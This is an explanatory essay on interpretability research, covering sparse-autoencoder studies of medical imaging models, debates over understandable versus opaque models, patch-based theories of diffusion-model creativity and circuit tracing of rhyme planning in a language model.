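In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to BiomedParse, a model trained on biomedical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. They used 1,228 CT and 616 MRI scans from ten institutions, cut into 909,873 two-dimensional images. The autoencoder they chose for each model had 8,192 features.

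They then compared how well the original numbers and a handful of features could identify anatomy:

| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers per image in the original model | 1,536 | 1,024 |
| Area under the curve, all original numbers | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| Area under the curve, ten features | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Correct name chosen, out of 100 features | 70 | 83 |

Wesp and colleagues describe the ten-feature results as 87.8% and 82.4% of the original performance. Those percentages are generous, because guessing already gives an area under the curve of 0.5. Ten features kept about 73% of the performance above guessing for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3, which is still a lot for so few features. As a control, the team repeated the analysis on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. The area under the curve was only 0.61 to 0.65, so the features do reflect something the models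 learned.

To name the features, the team selected 100 from each model, choosing those whose most strongly activating images showed the same organs most consistently. For each feature, they gave five of these images to MedGemma, Google's medical model for images and text, along with recorded details such as the type of scan and the anatomy shown, and had it write a description. A separate run of MedGemma was then given the same images with five descriptions, four of them written for other features, and had to pick the right one, which random guessing would do 20% of the time.

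This is a fairly easy test. The second run used the same images that the name was based on, so the test doesn't show that the name would fit new ones. The wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, so some may have been about a different part of the body, which would make them easy to rule out. No doctor checked the names, and Wesp and colleagues call such a check a key next step. The scans showed only normal anatomy, so the study can't show whether the models have features for disease.

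*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) looked for disease features in MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. Its autoencoder turned 512 numbers into 8,192 units, 30% of which never became active. MedGemma again supplied the names, but the check was harder. MedGemma received a name and a mixture of images, half of which activated the unit, and had to say which images matched the name. Guessing would be right half the time. MedGemma was right more than 70% of the time for 21 distinct names, compared with two for MedCLIP's original units. The highest score was 82%, for severe fluid in the lungs with trapped air.

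Renzulli and colleagues also measured how concentrated each unit's correlations were on one of the X-ray collection's 14 labels. A unit scores 0 if it is related to a single label and 3.8 if it is related equally to all of them. The average improved only from 2.38 to 2.25, so most units were still far from representing a single concept. The team wants medical experts to check the names.

### Features for Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI

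In *GeoSAE*, Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied BrainIAC, a model trained on brain MRI, without using an AI to name the features. They used 13,218 scans from the ADNI collection. A standard autoencoder worked poorly, with only 23 of its 1,536 features ever becoming active. The team then added a penalty that pushes the autoencoder to treat two scans alike when BrainIAC does, which raised the number of active features to 161.

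They named each feature after the recorded fact about the patient that it was most strongly correlated with. Age gets in the way here, because older people are more likely to have Alzheimer's disease and their brains differ for other reasons too. The researchers therefore removed its influence with a partial correlation:

ρ = (r_fd − r_fa r_da) / √((1 − r_fa²)(1 − r_da²))

The three correlations are between feature and diagnosis (r_fd), feature and age (r_fa), and diagnosis and age (r_da). If they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the correlation between feature and diagnosis after adjusting for age is 0.13, so more than half of the apparent link with the disease comes from age. Without this adjustment, the team would not have labelled any feature as related to Alzheimer's, because every feature correlated more strongly with age than with diagnosis.

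The 16 most frequently active features predicted which patients with mild memory and thinking problems would go on to develop Alzheimer's, with an area under the curve of 0.746, compared with 0.687 for all 768 of BrainIAC's numbers. Most of the gain came from using fewer numbers, since an ordinary statistical method that compressed the data to 16 numbers reached 0.734. The autoencoder also made it possible to label the features. Five of the 16 were related to Alzheimer's, six to sex and five to a genetic risk factor. The links with diagnosis were similar in a separate Australian collection.

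The list also revealed a possible shortcut, since between 11 and 29 features were associated with the make of the scanner, depending on the layer. The researchers could find these because ADNI records the make. Correlation can only name features that match recorded properties, and 122 of the 161 features matched none well enough to be named.

### Tracing a fault to one feature

Researchers have to change a feature to find out whether it affects the model's output, because a correlation can't show this. Sadanandan and Behzadan did so for a specific fault (*PSF-Med*, 2026).

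Models that answer questions about X-rays sometimes change their answer when a doctor rewords the question. A version of MedGemma with about four billion weights answered yes to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" but no when asked whether there was radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung, which means the same thing. Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 such reversals and used an existing autoencoder to see which features had changed, and feature 3818 stood out.

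The feature responded to the wording of the question. Its activity was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?". A casual question containing the word "evidence" produced an activity of only 68, so the feature wasn't simply detecting that word. The researchers concluded that formal wording activates the feature and makes the model more reluctant to say yes.

They tested this by subtracting the feature's contribution from the model's activity after the reworded question. On average, this undid 44.8% of the shift between yes and no, and in 23 of the 158 cases the original answer came back. They then switched the feature off for 4,407 questions:

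| Change | Answers that reversed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 switched off | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Questions reworded to a standard form | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Switching off a different feature of similar strength had almost no effect, so the improvement depended on which feature was switched off. This is much better evidence than a name that fits some examples. However, the explanation in terms of formality is incomplete. In one of the published examples, the casual question got a no and the formal one a yes, the opposite of the expected pattern. Rewording every question to a standard form also achieved two-thirds of the improvement, with a smaller loss of accuracy, and it doesn't require looking inside the model.

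### A good name is weak evidence

Most studies name only their best features. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) scored nearly all of the 16,384 features it found in MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes chest X-ray reports. A language model named each feature, then used the name to predict which new examples would activate it. The score combined how many of the activating examples the language model found with how often its predictions were right. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

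The 1.8% depends on the language model that chose the names, so it isn't an estimate of how much of MAIRA-2 people could ever understand. The researchers gave that model only the text, not the X-rays, because they doubted it could read the images. A better namer might raise the figure, but nobody knows by how much.

Even the well-named features often had effects their names didn't describe when the team turned them up. For the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed as intended with no other changes. One feature, named "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery", had a high score of 0.86, but turning it up in one report added a collapsed lung that the original report had ruled out. Perhaps the feature represents urgent findings, which radiologists report by phone. If so, its name fits the examples but misdescribes what the feature does.

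The naming scores may also be high even when there is nothing to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from language models with random weights can score about as well as those from trained models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead randomised part of the autoencoder, fixing either its feature patterns or the way the features activate at random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test that involved editing the model's activity.

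Defenders can answer that this is a fault in the scores, not necessarily in the features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared features from image models with concepts that people had already marked in photographs. Some of its measures clearly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, but others did not. Wesp and colleagues' control with random weights also suggests that their features are useful. But they left that control out of the naming test, so nobody knows how many of the control's features MedGemma would have matched with a convincing name.

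### A second run finds different features

Training an autoencoder starts from random settings, and different starting settings can produce a different list of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model and data. They counted a feature as shared if the other autoencoder had one with a closely matching pattern. Only 30% of the features were shared in Llama 3 8B, a model with about eight billion weights, and 42% in a much smaller model.

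Some of the unshared features had very high naming scores. One, for the small words common in legal language, scored 0.91 but had no close match in the second run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Later results vary a lot with the model and the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder kept 64 active at a time, and almost none when it kept 256. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) studied a model of patients' disease histories and trained three autoencoders on it. Of the features that were active often enough to compare, 53% appeared in at least two of them and 37% in all three. Neither study used medical images. The replication in GeoSAE doesn't show whether features reappear after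 retraining, because Nerrise and colleagues applied the same trained autoencoder to new patients instead of training a second one.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model, and found that a feature had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Features that almost never reappeared tended to be trivial, such as fragments of words. They also mattered less to the model's predictions, since removing them did little damage even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable features.

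Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features in different runs, taken together, represent much the same part of the model's activity. Similarly, one surveyor can describe a position in a field by how far north and east it is, and another by how far north-east and north-west, and both can be right. If that is what happens inside models, there may be no single correct list of features for part of a model's activity, and the instability is less alarming than it seems. It would still be awkward in a hospital, where a doctor might get a different explanation of the same diagnosis after an engineer retrained the autoencoder.

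### What the list leaves out

The rebuilt activity never matches the original exactly. In Wesp and colleagues' study, the autoencoders missed between 6% and 11% of the variation in BiomedParse's numbers, depending on the settings, and between 16% and 35% of the variation in DINOv3's. The size of this gap is a poor guide to what is missing. Despite the larger gap, DINOv3's features identified anatomy slightly better than BiomedParse's when the researchers used every feature. Some autoencoders also missed less than 9% of the variation in the copy with random weights.

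Concepts can be missing too. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that could name all the London boroughs. An autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. A feature can also miss some of the cases its name implies. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for words beginning with L that may stay inactive for "lion" because a separate "lion" feature covers that word. Someone who relied on the first feature's name would wrongly conclude that the word didn't begin with L.

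O'Neill and colleagues think much of this comes from training one autoencoder to cover everything. They trained autoencoders only on medical questions and answers, and these explained up to 20% more of the variation in a language model's activity on medical text than general-purpose ones of the same size. Less of the unexplained variation looked like features the autoencoder had missed. This is good evidence that some of the gap comes from the tools rather than the model's complexity, though the team tested only text. A specialised autoencoder may also be worse for finding shortcuts, which often have nothing to do with medicine.

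### From features to a diagnosis

If researchers had a complete, stable list of correctly named features, they would still have to find out how the model combines them. Even for the three-weight network, knowing what each input stands for doesn't reveal how the network compares the inputs.

The studies of CT and MRI mostly avoid this problem by adding a simple classifier. Nerrise and colleagues predicted Alzheimer's with a weighted sum of 16 features, which anyone can read. But the classifier's weights don't explain how BrainIAC turned a scan into those features. A feature labelled "Alzheimer's-related" could respond to a small hippocampus, large ventricles or both. The team's heatmaps of BrainIAC's attention suggest an answer, but the team didn't test whether they accurately show what the model relied on.

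Researchers have begun to trace longer chains of steps in language models. In medical imaging, Sadanandan and Behzadan's result is one of the few that connects an input to an output through a known feature. It covers only one link, in which formal wording activates feature 3818 and the feature changes the answer. In 43 of their 158 cases, removing the feature undid less than a quarter of the shift, so something else in the model must have caused most of it.

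## Can an imaging model be built to be understandable?

Heatmaps, altered images and lists of features are ways of explaining a model after it has been trained. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that when a decision deeply affects people's lives, engineers should instead build a model that people can understand. She thinks the meaning of "understand" depends on the subject. For a table of records, an understandable model may be a short list of rules, while for pictures it may be one that works in steps an expert would recognise.

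Part of the argument is that a separate explanation can't be completely right. If it matched the opaque model everywhere, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users can't tell when. An explanation can also predict the outputs correctly while describing the wrong calculation. For example, a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record may appear to use race, because race is correlated with both.

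This is a good objection to explanations that imitate a whole model, but it is weaker against those that answer one narrow question. For example, Xing and colleagues counted how often the direction of an X-ray beam changed a diagnosis, which did not require imitating the model.

### Does understanding cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that a more accurate model need not be harder to understand, and calls the opposite view, which many engineers hold, a myth. When Rudin helped predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data. Understanding the models mattered more than these differences, because it let the team find mistakes in the data, correct them and train again.

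Another of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. Three simple rules do about as well on data from one Florida county. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. But COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. So the example is weak evidence on whether accuracy requires complexity.

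Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate, understandable models often exist. When data are limited, many different models fit them about equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, and thinks that a large and varied set probably includes a simple one. This argument is plausible but not a proof, and it also suggests that simple models may drop out of the set as more data rule out candidates.

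These arguments lead to a proposed rule against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an understandable one performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the opaque model, and predicts that the rule would rarely, if ever, allow an opaque model. A weaker proposal would only make companies report how accurate the understandable alternatives are.

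Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests. A voxel means almost nothing by itself, and Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains on images. Researchers have therefore had to invent understandable designs specifically for images.

### Naming the findings first

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. The first is an ordinary network that looks at the picture and scores each item on a list of named findings. The second calculates the answer from those scores alone. Suppose that a model for knee X-rays scores three findings from 0 to 3 and then calculates

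severity = 0.6 × joint narrowing + 0.3 × bone spurs + 0.1 × calcification

If the scores are 2, 3 and 1, the severity is 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.2, and a radiologist can see that bone spurs contributed 0.9 of it. A radiologist who notices that the supposed spurs are a flaw in the image can change the 3 to 0, which lowers the severity to 1.3.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models for two tasks. One graded arthritis on a four-level scale from 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten findings. The other identified 200 species of bird from 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The researchers trained some models with both stages together, minimising

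loss = error in the answer + λ × error in the findings

where λ sets how much the findings matter. They trained others with the stages separate, so that the second stage learned only from the correct findings.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues then repeated the knee experiment with one finding at a time (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021). The table combines the two studies. Knee errors are root-mean-square errors, in grades.

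| Model | Knee error, ten findings | Knee error, one finding | Birds misidentified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stages trained together | 0.418 | 0.44–0.50 | 19.9% |
| Stages trained separately | 0.435 | 0.58–0.79 | 24.0% |
| Calculation from the correct findings, without the X-ray | 0.16 | 0.59–0.80 | – |
| Standard opaque network | 0.441 | – | 17.5% |

On knee X-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the opaque network. This is a favourable case, because radiologists use the same findings to decide the grade, so the findings contain nearly everything the model needs. When the model is given the correct findings, its error is only 0.16, so most of the bottleneck's error comes from misreading the X-ray in the first stage, which is still opaque. A radiologist can see that the model scored the bone spurs as severe, but not why.

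A named finding can also carry hidden information. When the stages were trained together, a single finding gave an error of 0.44 to 0.50, much lower than the correct value of that finding allows, so its score must have contained other information about the knee. A reader might take scores of 0.9 and 1.1 to both mean "mild bone spurs", while the second stage uses them to predict different grades. Training the stages separately largely prevents this, because the second stage never learns to use the hidden information. Separate training lowers accuracy only slightly on knees, but by about four percentage points on birds.

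Margeloiu and colleagues also made heatmaps of the bird models and found that predictions of "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. They acknowledge that the heatmaps may be inaccurate. But the training data gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so a network could get the wing pattern right by recognising the species from its head.

### Matching parts of a picture to stored examples

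Prototype networks don't need anyone to name the findings. During training, the network picks out parts of the training pictures as typical of each class, such as the head of a blue jay. It then classifies a new picture in three steps:

1. Compare each part of the picture with every stored part, using a measure of similarity that the network has learned.
2. Multiply the best similarity for each stored part by a weight.
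3. Add up the results for each class and choose the class with the highest total.

Suppose a network scores how closely a bird's head and throat match a sparrow's. If the similarities are 3 and 2, and both weights are 1, the sparrow gets 5 points. These matches are part of the network's actual calculation, unlike an explanation produced afterwards. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they were built from, though harder to train.

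However, a match doesn't show how two parts are similar. An opaque network calculates the similarity, and it might match two heads because of their shape, their colour or the blur of the background. Rudin describes one example tentatively, saying that a prototype "seems to consider the abdomen and leg". Rudin criticises heatmaps for a similar weakness. In a hospital, two patches of tissue could match because they came from the same scanner. An engineer could test for this by changing the brightness of one patch and checking whether the similarity falls.

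### From age to image, and back

Koen Van Leemput's research group has built a model of brain MRI with no opaque first stage. Most networks learn to go from a scan to a person's age. The model that Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2025) describe in *A lightweight generative model for interpretable subject-level prediction* learns how age changes a scan:

t = m + x w_G + η

Here t is the brightness of every voxel, m is the average scan, and x is the person's age minus the average age. The map w_G gives the change in each voxel's brightness per year of age. The term η covers all other effects of the person and the scanner. The model represents η as patterns of voxels that vary together, plus separate noise for each voxel.

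To estimate someone's age, the software works backwards to the value of x that best explains the scan:

x = w_D · (t − m) / (w_D · w_G), where w_D = C⁻¹ w_G

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and C is the covariance matrix of η.

The earlier example of a suppressor variable shows why the model needs two maps. The measurements were 7 in diseased tissue and 5 in healthy tissue, and the scanner had brightened both equally. Disease affects only the first, so w_G is (1, 0), and the brightness pattern is (1, 1). Leaving out the average scan, the model splits the measurements into

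(7, 5) = 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (1, 1)

and reports a disease signal of 2. This is the same subtraction as before, so the weights it uses for prediction are again (1, −1). With w_G as well, a doctor can see that the disease isn't in the healthy tissue, which the model uses only to measure the brightness.

Haufe's correction, described earlier, also gives a map of the disease signal, but Mauri and colleagues show that the map is the same whichever voxels a model uses, as long as its predictions are accurate. Their own model computes its predictions from its map. The software can also keep a person's η and change x to turn a 47-year-old's scan into a picture of the same brain at 80.

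The team trained the model on different numbers of UK Biobank scans and tested it on 1,000 other people. With up to 2,600 training scans, it generally estimated age more accurately than SFCN, a leading deep network. SFCN did better with more scans. The understandable model was clearly better at telling men from women, but the team couldn't always get SFCN to perform as well as its developers had reported, especially on that task, so a better-tuned network might have done as well. Collections of scans for a particular disease usually contain at most 1,000 to 3,000 people, roughly the range where the understandable model is competitive.

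The model correctly classified 88.1% of a group of 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 336 healthy people. Calling everyone healthy would have been right 77% of the time, and the patients were on average 33 years older, which made the task easier. The team had included age in the model as a separate influence on the scan. When they left it out, accuracy fell only to 87.4%, but the map of "disease" largely showed ageing. So even a model that anyone can inspect may mislead people about the disease if it omits something that affects both the disease and the scan.

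The model also becomes more complicated with more data. The best number of patterns for describing η was 20 with 100 training scans, 367 with 2,600 and 3,333 with 7,800. A person can examine the first few, one of which seems to be overall brightness, but not thousands. The map of ageing remains a single picture, but it is incomplete because other software had first warped every brain to a standard shape, which removes some of the shrinkage.

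Another approach is to give a model measurements that already have names. *Explainable brain age prediction*, by De Bonis, Fasano and colleagues, compared models that used anatomical measurements from a standard program, FreeSurfer, with three-dimensional networks that used the scans themselves. The two kinds of model performed similarly at hospitals left out of the training data. But the measurement-based model highlighted on a further independent test was also a deep network, and the researchers needed a post hoc method, SHAP, to explain it. The study is good evidence that named measurements contain most of the information useful for estimating age, but it doesn't show that a simple formula can combine them as well as a deep network can.

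### Comparing the left breast with the right

Mirai is an opaque network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) investigated what Mirai relies on by replacing the image of one breast with a mirror image of the other. Mirai then consistently predicted low risk, even for women with lesions that needed attention, which suggested that it depends heavily on differences between the breasts.

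The team, including Rudin, built a simpler model around that idea. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's first network, which turns each image into a grid of features, and replaces the rest. It subtracts the left grid from the right and finds the small window where they differ most. It does this for two camera angles, and the risk score is the average of the two windows' differences. If the differences are 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.5. A radiologist can see both windows on the mammogram.

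Sun, Thrun and Kampffmeyer (2025), in *VMRA-MaR*, later compared the same two models on Swedish mammograms while testing a model of their own. The figures are areas under the curve:

| Mammograms | Cancer within | AsymMirai | Mirai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American (Donnelly and colleagues) | 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| American (Donnelly and colleagues) | 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Swedish (Sun and colleagues) | 1 year | 0.80 | 0.92 |
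| Swedish (Sun and colleagues) | 5 years | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Donnelly and colleagues call the loss slight, but guessing would give an area under the curve of 0.5, so AsymMirai loses about a quarter of Mirai's advantage over guessing at five years on the American data and about half on the Swedish data. The Swedish results should be treated with some caution because Sun and colleagues also list almost equal overall concordance indexes for the two models, 0.81 and 0.82, which are hard to reconcile with such different areas under the curve.

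AsymMirai also explains only part of Mirai's behavior. The correlation between their scores was about 0.7, so differences between the breasts account for roughly half the variation in Mirai's scores. These differences seem to be a real medical cue. *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026) estimated the age of each breast from its mammogram and found that the two estimates differed more before cancer in two collections, though the statistical evidence was modest.

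The visible windows helped the team recognise some false alarms. In one woman, the window marked a difference that arose because one image left out a breast implant, and in another it marked the effect of poor positioning. Mirai correctly rated the first woman as low risk but rated the second as high risk, and its score alone did not show why.

The windows can't show faults in the network that produces the features. For cancer within three years, AsymMirai's area under the curve was 0.63 for African American women and 0.73 for white women. Donnelly and colleagues trace this gap to the part they took from Mirai, whose training data included few African American patients. Mirai had a similar gap, 0.69 versus 0.77.

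### Where opaque networks still win

In these comparisons, opaque networks were better at identifying birds, predicting breast cancer, and estimating age from more than a few thousand scans. Some of the difference comes from the design of the understandable models, which people can still improve, so it doesn't prove that these tasks require incomprehensible complexity. Mauri and colleagues added one term to their model so that ageing could speed up in later life. This reduced the average error on a separate collection of scans from 4.73 to 4.36 years, and the model remained easy to understand.

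The same is partly true of AsymMirai. In *Mammo-FM*, Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025) replaced its first network with a newer one and trained the model partly to imitate Mirai's predictions. Its area under the curve on mammograms from Boston rose by about 26–36%. But a Mirai-style model, which combines the images in an opaque way, performed even better when they used the same network in it. AsymMirai's first stage also remained opaque, although they used a sparse autoencoder to describe some of its features.

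A harder limit is that people have to choose the form of an understandable model, and may leave out something useful. AsymMirai can't respond to a sign of cancer risk that looks the same in both breasts, because subtracting one side from the other removes it. A concept bottleneck isn't supposed to use a finding that nobody has named, and Margeloiu and colleagues point out that a complete list of concepts may be hard to get. Rudin argues that if a pattern is important enough to help an opaque model, an understandable model might find it too. But it can do so only if its form allows that pattern, as when Mauri and colleagues let ageing follow a curve.

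Better performance therefore doesn't always require a model too complex to understand, and engineers who have only a few thousand scans should try an understandable model before an opaque one. The evidence for understandable models is much weaker with the largest collections of images. In the knee and mammogram models, an opaque network first turns the image into findings or features, and people can understand only the steps after that. Mauri and colleagues' model is the only one here that people can follow all the way from the voxels to the answer, and it performed worse than the deep network once that network had enough scans to learn from.

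## Can anyone explain how AI makes a new picture or a poem?

Mauri and colleagues' model can turn a scan of a 47-year-old's brain into a picture of the same brain at 80. People can follow how it does this because they designed the formula. Many image generators are instead diffusion models, which learn steps that nobody designed. The idea behind these models came from physics. Ordered patterns normally dissolve into disorder, and researchers trained a network to do the reverse, as Ganguli (2026) recounts in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*.

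### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

To train a diffusion model, engineers mix each training picture with random noise:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

When a is 1 the picture is clean, and when a is 0 it is pure noise. The network receives the noisy picture and estimates the noise, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To make a new picture, software starts with pure noise and repeats three steps many times:

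1. The network estimates the noise in the current picture.
2. The software removes a small part of that noise.
3. The software raises a slightly and passes the result back to the network.

Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the clean picture underneath. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from what would happen if a network learned to do this perfectly. Its estimate would be a weighted average of all the training pictures:

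estimate = Σ w_i × picture_i, with w_i proportional to exp(−d_i² / 2(1 − a))

Here d_i is the distance between the noisy picture and √a times training picture i. Suppose there are two training pictures, with squared distances of 4 and 5. When 1 − a is 0.5, their weights are 73% and 27%. When 1 − a falls to 0.1, the same distances give weights of 99% and 1%. Each step also moves the noisy picture closer to whichever training picture has the most weight, which increases that weight. The process ends with an exact copy of one training picture.

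Real diffusion models sometimes copy their training images, but they also make pictures that are far from any of them. They can make new pictures only because the network has not learned its task perfectly. Most failures to learn the task would produce a mess, and the puzzle is why this one produces sensible pictures.

### A mosaic of patches

Kamb and Ganguli's answer applies to convolutional networks, which perform the same small calculation all over a picture. This limits them in two ways. Each pixel of the output depends only on a patch of nearby pixels, and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it is. Kamb and Ganguli worked out mathematically what the best possible network would do under each limit:

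| Limits on the network | What it would generate |
| --- | --- |
| None | Exact copies of training pictures |
| Treats all positions alike | Training pictures, possibly shifted sideways, up or down |
| Uses only local patches | Mosaics of training patches, each in its original position |
| Both | Mosaics of training patches in any position |

With both limits, the formula compares the patch around each pixel with every patch of the same size in the training pictures. It averages the central pixels of the training patches, again giving more weight to closer matches. The software then moves the pixel's value slightly towards that average. Different parts of the picture can therefore match different training pictures.

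Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of one all-black and one all-white picture. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each picture is only six pixels joined in a ring, black is −1, white is 1, and a patch is a pixel with its two neighbours. Partway through, the noisy picture is

0.6, 0.9, 0.7, −0.9, 0.1, −0.8

These numbers add up to 0.6, which is above zero, so the picture as a whole is closer to white, and a perfect network would turn it all white. A network limited to patches adds up three numbers at a time and gets 0.7, 2.2, 0.7, −0.1, −1.6 and −0.1. If each pixel takes the colour of its closest match, the first three turn white and the last three turn black. The fifth pixel started out slightly white but turned black because of its neighbours. The result is a half-white, half-black picture that is not in the training set.

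Kamb and Ganguli prove that in a finished picture, every pixel equals the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. In the ring, each pixel therefore has the majority colour of its patch. With two training pictures, 20 pictures meet this condition in a ring of six pixels, 324 in a ring of twelve and 103,684 in a ring of 24. Mosaics like these fit what Boden calls combinational creativity, because they arrange familiar parts in a new way.

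### How well the formula predicts real pictures

Kamb and Ganguli trained two standard convolutional designs, a U-Net and a ResNet, on small pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. They then gave a trained network and the formula the same starting noise and compared the two finished pictures. The median r², the share of the variation in brightness that the formula predicted, was roughly 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the network and the set of pictures. So the formula predicts which picture a network will make, not just the general style.

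The formula depends partly on the networks, because the researchers had to measure how large a patch each network used at each stage. The patches start large and shrink, so the network produces the broad layout before the details. For the U-Net trained on faces, the version of the formula that keeps patches in their original positions fitted better, perhaps because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in all the pictures.

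The theory also explains a well-known fault. The networks trained on clothes sometimes made trousers with three legs or shirts with three arms, and the formula made the same mistakes when it started from the same noise. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture can turn into a leg without any information about how many legs there already are. This is harmless in a fashion picture, but a false detail in a reconstructed scan is not.

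The formula's predictions are less accurate when a network includes attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. For 100 pictures from a publicly available U-Net with attention, the median r² between prediction and picture was 0.77. The formula for a perfect, copying network scored 0.48 on the same pictures, so the patch theory accounted for a little over half of what copying left unexplained. Most often, the network produced a recognisable object where the formula predicted a less coherent mosaic with similar shapes and colours. Kamb and Ganguli do not yet have a theory of how attention does this.

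Other researchers have extended the idea. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) brings several patch-based theories into one framework. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) adapts the theory to models that build pictures from a fixed set of tokens, and measures distance by counting the tokens that differ. *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026), a paper on diffusion models built from transformers, cites Lukoianov and colleagues' finding that locality emerges from the statistics of the training data. If so, a network may come to rely on patches even when its design doesn't force it to, which would help explain why the theory partly works for networks with attention. But Kamb and Ganguli's formula has no term for the written requests that popular image generators respond to.

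The weights in the formula might also help identify the training pictures behind a new one, and *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a method based on them. The list may often be long, because a mosaic can draw on a great many pictures. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) cites a study by Dai and Gifford whose title describes diffusion models' outputs as "often unattributable".

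Lillicrap and Kording asked whether a trained network has a compact description. For these small networks, the answer is partly yes. The formula is two lines long, and Kamb and Ganguli derived it without working out what any individual weight does. However, using it requires every patch in the training set, so the description is compact only if the training data isn't counted. Ganguli writes in his essay that theory can now explain the origins of creativity in diffusion models, but that "we barely have any scientific understanding" of what AI systems can do and where they fail.

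### How researchers trace the choice of a word

Nobody has a similar formula for poems. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and researchers try to trace the steps behind a single token. The best-known method comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one token and their effects on each other:

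1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activity it receives, while a transcoder uses a short list of active features to predict what the model's next calculation will produce from that activity.
2. Run the model on one text, with the transcoder in place of the layers that process each token. Add corrections for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, and keep the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as they were in the original run.
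3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the score of the next token. This is the feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection.
4. Delete the least influential features and connections, then group and name the rest by hand.
5. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, if a feature for "rhymes with *it*" has an activity of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a "rabbit" feature, it adds 2 to that feature.

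The last step is essential because the graph describes a substitute for the model. Without the corrections, the best transcoder for a small test model led to the same next token as the original only about half the time, on texts chosen to leave out the easiest cases. The corrections make the substitute's outputs match the model's, but its steps may still differ. The graph also shows what information the attention layers moved, but not why they moved it. Deleting the weakest features typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but the remaining graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

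### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that produces one token at a time could write the second line up to its last word before choosing a rhyme. The team expected to find this, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

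The graph suggested otherwise. Features for the sound of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like" earlier in that line, through features for making comparisons.

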